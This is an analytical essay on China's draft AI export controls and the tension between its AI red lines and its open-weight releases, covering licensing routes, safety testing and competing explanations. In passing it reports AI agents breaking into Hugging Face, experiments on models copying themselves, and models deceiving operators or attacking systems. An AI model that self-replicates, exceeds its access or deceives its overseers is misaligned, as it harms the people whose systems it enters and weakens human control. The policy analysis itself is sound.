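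Chinese companies would get the same treatment for some other exports, including those for their own computing centres abroad and for joint research that uses foreign resources. Xinhua reports that the ministry also promised extra support for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

The ministry has yet to set the procedures and criteria for automatic licences. "Open source" also needs a definition. According to the People's Daily article, the term mostly means open weights when applied to AI models, so officials probably intend an ordinary open-weight release to qualify.

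### One model, five routes abroad

Suppose a Chinese company has a model with 3 trillion parameters, trained in China with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and no core or important data, and nobody treats it as a prohibited hacking tool. If the draft became final unchanged, the model would be restricted because of its size alone, and the company's obligations would depend on how the model reached foreign users.

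| Route | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| People abroad download weights that are already public | No licence |
| The company publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
| A foreign company runs the weights on its own servers | Ordinary licence |
| The Chinese company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Possibly an automatic licence, if the risk is fairly controllable |
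| Foreign customers send requests to the model in China through an API (a connection between programs) | No licence |

The exemption for public technology doesn't cover its first publication. National Law Review warns that the first release of a restricted model would have to go through the automatic licence procedure. The exemption also covers only what a company has published, so a later sale of unpublished training code would still require an ordinary licence.

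That ordinary licence is much more burdensome. The company must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before it begins substantive negotiations with the foreign customer, and must then obtain the export licence itself.

These controls do not cover API access, because the customer receives the model's answers but not its weights. If the company moves the weights to a foreign data centre to serve those customers faster, however, that transfer needs its own assessment.

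The draft controls are stricter on putting weights on a foreign company's servers than on publishing them, although publication gives the same weights to that company and everyone else. If the ministry refused permission to supply a customer in Singapore, the developer could apply to publish the model, get an automatic licence, and let the customer download it. The developer would then lose the chance to sell the weights exclusively, which may deter a company that wants income from a private deal but not one that intended to publish anyway.

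The scientists who signed the dialogue statements would probably want the opposite order. A developer can ask a single known customer to install a correction or switch the model off, but it doesn't know whom to ask once the model is published.

### Whether an automatic licence could stop a release

As the ministry describes it, an automatic licence would mainly record a release. Judging by what companies must provide under the interim rule, the record would include the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, intended use and expected value of the export. With an open release, anyone anywhere can receive the model, and its use is unknown. The announcement's summary of the form doesn't mention test results for hacking, biological knowledge or self-copying, and an official with only this information couldn't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

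Immediate approval also leaves no time to assess a model before its release. Even the partial British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came a week after the model's launch. Chen Bing proposed both export controls and a security assessment for frontier technology. The ministries adopted the export controls but have not so far proposed an assessment for open releases.

The record could still be useful because officials would learn of a release before it happened and could put informal pressure on the company. They already had enough influence to bring the largest developers to meetings before any rule existed. Because the eligibility criteria remain open, officials could also decide that a particular model doesn't qualify for automatic treatment and require the company to apply for an ordinary licence.

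The draft could block an open release outright in one way. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so a model classified as a prohibited generator of malicious code could not get one. This would depend on the developer classifying its own model honestly or a government laboratory testing it first. A developer that had spent a year on a model would have a strong incentive to classify it as a programming assistant instead.

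Akin reads the exemption for public technology as applying to every AI entry, including prohibited ones, so a prohibition would also stop applying once a tool was public. Controlling a file that everyone has would be pointless, but the exemption gives companies a reason to publish early. ChinaTalk sees an incentive to rush to release models above the thresholds before the rules become final.

Export controls are also limited as a safety measure because they apply only at the border. A criminal in Shenzhen could use a restricted model against a Chinese hospital without exporting anything. The controls also would not cover an agent that copied itself from one Chinese server to another.

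The ministry could make the automatic licence more useful by adding two modest requirements, test results with the filing and a 30-day wait before publication. Outside testers would then have time to examine the model while delaying its release could still help. This would be close to what the London signatories recommended for frontier open-weight models. It would also be slower than "file and export", so the ministry would have to give up part of its promise to the industry.

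### Protecting technology or making AI safer

Early commentary mostly treated the draft as a way to protect Chinese technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as the latest move to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, quoted in The Straits Times, notes that China has a growing edge in the three sectors. Chinese analysts gave a similar reason in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), which mentions national security and "preventing the outflow of core technologies".

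The choice of legal instrument supports this reading. The catalogue is based on China's trade laws and is separate from its controls on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. In recent years, according to ChinaTalk, the ministry has mainly used the catalogue for fields in which China dominates world production, such as rare earths and battery materials. The duty to register a change of controller would apply to another deal like Meta's purchase of Manus, regardless of whether the acquired company's agents are dangerous.

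The two entries on hacking are the best evidence for reading the controls as a safety measure. A government that cared only about commercial advantage would have little reason to ban exports of malicious-code generators, though it might want to keep them for its own use as weapons. ChinaTalk makes roughly the same distinction, putting models and chips mainly under intellectual property, hacking tools and training data under state security, and agents in between. It adds that Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property affects national security, so officials may not see two separate purposes.

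The compute threshold could support either reading. The same figure appears in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and in an American export rule of January 2025. The American rule covered the weights of advanced closed models but not published weights, and Washington rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation of parts of the rule by the Chinese research institute CCID, is on a Commerce Ministry website with a note expressing hope that it will help Chinese government departments. The ministry acknowledges that it consulted international practice. This evidence suggests that its officials borrowed the number from abroad, but it doesn't show which foreign purpose they had in mind.

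The exemption for API access fits the goal of protecting technology slightly better than the goal of safety. It lets foreign customers use the model while its design stays in China. A safety regulator might also prefer an API to a download, but would then want to require the company to monitor its users, and the ministry's exemption has no such condition.

Automatic licences for open releases fit poorly with both readings of the draft, since they let companies give away the weights of their best models. They undermine the aim of protecting technology less than the aim of preventing misuse. An attacker needs only the finished model, while a competitor that wants to build the next one needs the training methods, the source code and the knowledge of what failed, all of which the company can keep private.

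Protecting technology therefore explains more of the AI entries than safety does, though safety probably explains some of the strictest. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is showing it can shut off the flow of open models, but isn't doing so now. The licensing system would make a shutoff fairly easy, because the ministry could make automatic approval harder to get without changing the thresholds. The ministry's approval criteria will be better evidence of its aims than the draft is. If they include tests for dangerous capabilities, the case for reading the controls as safety policy will be much stronger.

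## Why both positions persist: competing explanations

Under the October draft, Chinese companies could go on publishing their best weights while the Ministry of Commerce promised to keep AI under human control. Observers in China and abroad have explained this combination in five ways. Some think the published models aren't yet dangerous enough for the red lines to matter. Others see openness as a kind of security, and others attribute it to strategy and commerce. The scientists who signed the statements may also have little say in the decisions, or Chinese leaders may mean something other than runaway AI when they talk about control. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so it helps to compare what we would expect under each with what happened.

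### American models as an early warning

Several Chinese experts have told Webster that if AI systems start behaving in dangerous and unexpected ways, American companies will probably find out first. On this view, the red lines describe abilities that published Chinese models don't have. Chinese officials can watch American models, which by Silicon Valley's usual estimate are about six months ahead. If something goes wrong, they can block the next open release or allow it once the developer has fixed that problem. A company can then endorse the red lines and publish its weights without contradicting itself.

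The American lead may even encourage China to release its models. In *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 discussion among writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lily Ottinger suggested that Beijing would see little harm in releasing a model if its American equivalent had already come out without causing trouble.

If officials and companies think this way, Chinese caution should increase after American incidents. Efforts to filter hacking material out of training data fit that expectation best. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by autumn Moonshot and Tencent were filtering out such material, although their models were still behind the American ones.

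Qwen2.5-72B fits the experts' argument worst. If the Fudan researchers read the Beijing statement correctly, this model had crossed the red line on self-replication by the end of 2024, and Chinese developers went on publishing stronger ones. The argument therefore depends on the Shanghai laboratory's looser definition, under which a model that copies itself on a prepared machine has not crossed the line.

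The argument also depends on warnings arriving in time. Suppose a dangerous tendency shows up three months after an American model goes on sale, and the company needs two more months to understand and report it. If Chinese developers are four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, an equally capable Chinese model has already been public for a month, and the warning can only help with the next release. With a six-month lag, officials would have one month to act before the release.

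Moonshot had even less time with Kimi K3. The company published K3's weights on 27 July, after the Hugging Face break-in had become public knowledge. Moonshot could reasonably say that K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, but it would have had only days to work out whether K3 shared the behaviour that led to the break-in.

Although China follows in some respects, its companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so any danger from users removing safeguards or retraining a capable model may well appear in a Chinese model first. American companies that keep their systems on their own servers can't use those systems to provide early warning of such dangers.

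Webster claims only that the follower's advantage may give officials confidence, not that it makes open release safe. He cites Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, who thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to stop open releases of the most advanced models while still allowing others. Webster expects officials to try narrower remedies, such as keeping dangerous biological information out of the training data, before a ban.

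### Holding the weights as a form of security

Gu Lingyun describes open weights as infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, which suggests that publishing them strengthens national security. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Lei develop this argument in an article that Cheung and Wang summarise. Zhang and Xu argue that switching from a foreign closed model to a Chinese closed model would keep data in China and allow oversight, but the model's owner could still cut off the service. An organisation avoids that risk only if it has the weights.

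Zhang also sees an advantage abroad. He expects countries that build on Chinese open models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules alone. If he is right, a country that wants others to adopt its safety rules has a reason to publish its models, though the rules that spread this way may not be about loss of control.

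Events in June 2026 fit this explanation best. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, from an Australian security think tank, reports that Zhipu released a large open model the day after Anthropic cut off international access to Fable 5. Zhipu can't have prepared the release in a day, so the timing was probably a coincidence. But a foreign bank that had built its software around Fable 5 would have run into the weakness Zhang describes.

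ByteDance fits the national security explanation least well. If national security required open weights, officials would probably press one of the country's largest AI companies to publish its main models, and there is no sign that they have. According to The Strategist, the chair's statement at the 2026 World AI Conference called an open-source ecosystem an important path for AI, but also asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters such as intellectual property.

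The sovereignty argument explains why a Chinese ministry wants its own copy of a model better than it explains why everyone else should have one. A developer could supply the weights to ministries, banks and the army under contract without publishing them. Fu Ying's point about inspection partly fills this gap, because outsiders can examine only the models they can obtain. The record supports her, since CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 to test it and the Fudan researchers chose open-weight models for their copying experiments.

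Having the weights also protects against a different danger from the one in the scientists' statements. A ministry with its own copy doesn't have to worry that a foreign supplier will switch the model off, but it still has to worry that the model might deceive its operators. Although it can look for signs of deception more easily than a customer of a closed service can, it may not find them.

### Computing power, customers and chips

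Cheung and Wang call China's support for open weights a calculated strategy. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion. Chinese companies can't match that with hardware, so they publish their models and let developers around the world run and improve them. Publication also wins over foreigners who distrust Chinese online services, and it helps Chinese chipmakers.

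*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila, adds that Chinese laboratories save money by building on one another's releases. It also argues that free models reduce what American companies can charge. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese customers pay little for AI text services, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth. Laboratory leaders told them that the government had not pressured laboratories to close their weights, and that Alibaba's more closed policy on some models was a business decision.

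Kotasthane and colleagues agree that strategy and commerce matter, but reject the claim that companies publish their models mainly because they lack the chips to serve users. Training a model requires a fixed number of chips for a few weeks or months, while serving it requires more chips as the number of users grows. If a shortage of chips for serving users were the reason, companies with few chips would publish their models and those with many would sell access. But Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, publishes the most models, and Meta published its models without facing export controls. The paper also reports unused capacity at Chinese cloud providers.

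This objection works for Alibaba but is weaker for the industry overall. Alibaba rents computers to people who build on Qwen, so it can earn money from a free model in a way that DeepSeek and Moonshot can't. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said this, and its cloud revenue rose 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter. ByteDance, which is also very large, keeps its main models closed, while the smaller DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs. One would expect this pattern if a shortage of chips did matter. The shortage probably influences the start-ups more than it does Alibaba.

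If companies publish their models for commercial reasons, they would do so when they are behind and stop when they can earn more by selling access. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said something close to this in March 2024, when his company's own model was still closed. He thought it would probably be irrational to publish a leading model, and that "it's the laggards who might do that instead". In August 2025, after Moonshot published Kimi K2, he described the decision as partly a matter of belief and partly a market strategy. For example, a start-up could train a specialised legal agent on top of K2 and become a customer.

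Alibaba best supports the commercial explanation, since it withheld its strongest models and then resumed publishing once it could ask other hosting companies for a share of their revenue. Moonshot is the hardest company to explain this way. Its technicians told a writer for The Strategist in May 2026 that the research team favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. If money alone had decided, the marketing team should have won. The restrictive licence for Kimi K3 looks like a compromise between the two teams. Ottinger also heard support for open release from Chinese researchers, who learned from open-source software before the AI boom and feel they should give something back.

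The timing of the draft controls also counts against a purely commercial explanation. In August 2026, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that Beijing would begin gradual restrictions around late 2028. They thought the market would have to shrink to a few large companies, foreign developers would have to become dependent on Chinese cloud services, and American companies would have to lose most of their power to charge high prices before that happened. By their own account, only the first of these changes was well under way. The ministries published their draft two months later. Something more urgent than commercial advantage probably hurried them, most likely hacking and the fear of losing technology to foreign buyers. The prediction may still hold for open releases, which the draft leaves almost unrestricted.

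### Whether the scientists' advice reaches decisions

Perhaps the two positions coexist because different people hold them. Scientists sign nonbinding statements, while companies and ministries decide what to publish. Graylin and colleagues found that loss of control is largely absent from laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutes are paying it more attention, and that developers treat safety as compliance with government rules. Ottinger had the same impression from talking to Chinese researchers, who she said make their models only as safe as the law requires because they are short of computing power.

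The draft export controls treat open releases as one would expect if this explanation were correct. The London signatories had asked for testing and, where necessary, a delay before developers publish frontier weights. Six months later, the ministries proposed a licence that companies would receive when they filed. Officials may have considered the statement, but they didn't follow it on this point.

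Zhipu doesn't fit the division between advisers and decision-makers, because Zhang Peng signed the Beijing red lines as its chief executive. His signature may have had no effect, but a lack of authority can't be the reason.

Some evidence also suggests that Chinese advisers can influence official language. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) traces Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" to ethical norms from 2021, written by a committee of experts who advised the science ministry and chaired by Xue Lan. The phrase appeared again in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and then in his 2026 speech. Xue later signed three of the dialogue statements. The dialogues can't have produced the phrase, because they began two years after the norms, but at least one signatory clearly had a channel to the leadership.

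The draft's entries on AI agents could also reflect the scientists' concerns. The ministries would measure how well an agent plans, divides up tasks and operates other systems. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reads this as attention to AI's ability to act by itself and the resulting security risks. But agents are also commercially valuable, so officials might have chosen the same measures to protect Chinese technology.

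Some signatories use their influence to promote openness. In May 2025, eight months after signing the Venice statement, Zhipu's Tang Jie wrote in People's Daily that the industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs", with open models to develop the ecosystem and closed ones to protect national security. He was explaining how to apply Xi Jinping's political doctrine to AI, so the leadership may have influenced him at least as much as he influenced it.

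Even an adviser who wanted officials to hold back a particular model might not know whom to persuade. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026), a podcast episode recorded in Beijing, leaves open whether the cyberspace regulator, the planning agency or a new body is responsible for AI safety. ChinaTalk's writers disagree about how much officials know before a release. Aqib Zakaria sees no government system for catching a dangerous model in time. Irene Zhang concedes that formal registration doesn't test for biological dangers, but thinks the regulator is in close enough contact with the laboratories to have some idea of what they will release.

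### Diplomacy, state control or sincere concern

The remaining explanation is that Chinese warnings about control are less about runaway AI than they sound. They may be meant to make China look responsible abroad, or may refer mostly to the state's control over information. But MIRI presents its collection of Chinese statements as evidence of a real desire to coordinate on the dangers of AI.

In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council about AI becoming a "runaway wild horse" and said that people must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore.

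But every official statement in the collection comes from an international meeting or a document addressed at least partly to foreigners, so the statements could be only diplomacy. Officials' statements to Chinese audiences are better evidence. On 8 July 2026, nine days before his speech in Shanghai, Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from saying that AI might go wrong to saying that it is going wrong. The phrase doesn't refer specifically to loss of control, but Xi had little diplomatic reason to use it with that audience.

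The release of version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework also counts against the diplomatic reading. Sheehan and Singer point out that the regulator presented it at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later. There, China promoted a plan for international cooperation on using AI.

The state-control reading has more support. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control over information. Sheehan adds that China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with risky content, so Xi's call for emergency response systems doesn't necessarily refer to stopping a runaway agent.

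China's rules are strict with services that reach the Chinese public and relaxed about downloads, which is roughly what one would expect if officials care mostly about information. A dissident could in theory run an uncensored open model at home, but Webster doubts that this frightens the party. The best models need hardware costing millions of dollars. Anyone who used one to reach large numbers of people in China would also have to go through platforms with identity checks and surveillance, so the party can control what its citizens read without controlling the weights.

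The passages on runaway agents in recent state documents are the hardest part of the record to explain as concern about political content. The regulator's Wang Lihong, for example, warned about models that attack real systems. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati describes a meaning of control that lies between political control and control of runaway AI. To her, an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's Shanghai speech, seemed to define human control broadly enough to include preserving people's own judgement and power. Someone who holds that view could sincerely worry about machines without sharing Western researchers' focus on superintelligence.

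Sincerity about the risk probably varies more between scientists, companies and officials than between countries. Among the scientists, Zeng Yi has expressed concern consistently to quite different audiences. He signed the 2023 appeal to pause giant AI experiments, and told an interviewer in 2024 that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. The companies show much less sign of such concern. Officials' views are harder to judge, but they could be sincere and still allow open releases if they believe, like the experts Webster spoke to, that the danger is some way off.

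### Critics of the combination

Several Western analysts think China will eventually have to choose between openness and security. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, argues that the two will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, quotes Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, who thinks China may decide, as the United States did with Mythos, that some models are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

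Chinese critics tend to object to particular releases rather than to open source in general. Gu Lingyun both values open weights and worries about them, and Huang Li's negative list would not restrict models outside it. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast episode from a Tsinghua University research centre, discusses open models as a possible global public good and the governance problems that stronger ones create. Its host, Xiao Qian, has called for China and the United States to cooperate on existential risks from AI.

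Tang Jie's "two legs" argument is one reply to the charge of inconsistency. It holds that China can publish most models and withhold the few that matter for national security. Chen Bing's three tiers would turn this into rules. But, as CNAS points out, nobody can yet measure dangerous capabilities reliably. Some models will therefore end up in the wrong tier, and an open model wrongly judged safe spreads around the world.

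ChinaTalk suggests another reply, which it presents as an explanation for much of Xi's speech. In this view, if AI is a normal technology like the internet, it makes sense to spread it as widely as possible and protect it with good cybersecurity, and Americans see a contradiction only because they expect AI to be more extreme. The position is coherent, but the comparison is weak because running an outdated web browser mostly endangers the user's own computer, while someone running an old but capable model can use it against everyone else. Jordan Schneider, who hosted the discussion, thought the normal-technology view might be right but might also be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong".

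Webster doubts that there is much of a puzzle. He argues that asking why Beijing hasn't banned open weights assumes there was good reason to expect a ban. He compares this to American scholars spending years asking why China hadn't become democratic as it grew richer, when they might have learned more by studying how its politics worked. His argument is a useful caution against assuming that Chinese officials must think like Western safety researchers. But the question also comes from within China, where Huang Li and Chen Bing have asked, in Chinese and for a Chinese audience, which models are too dangerous to publish. The ministries have yet to answer.
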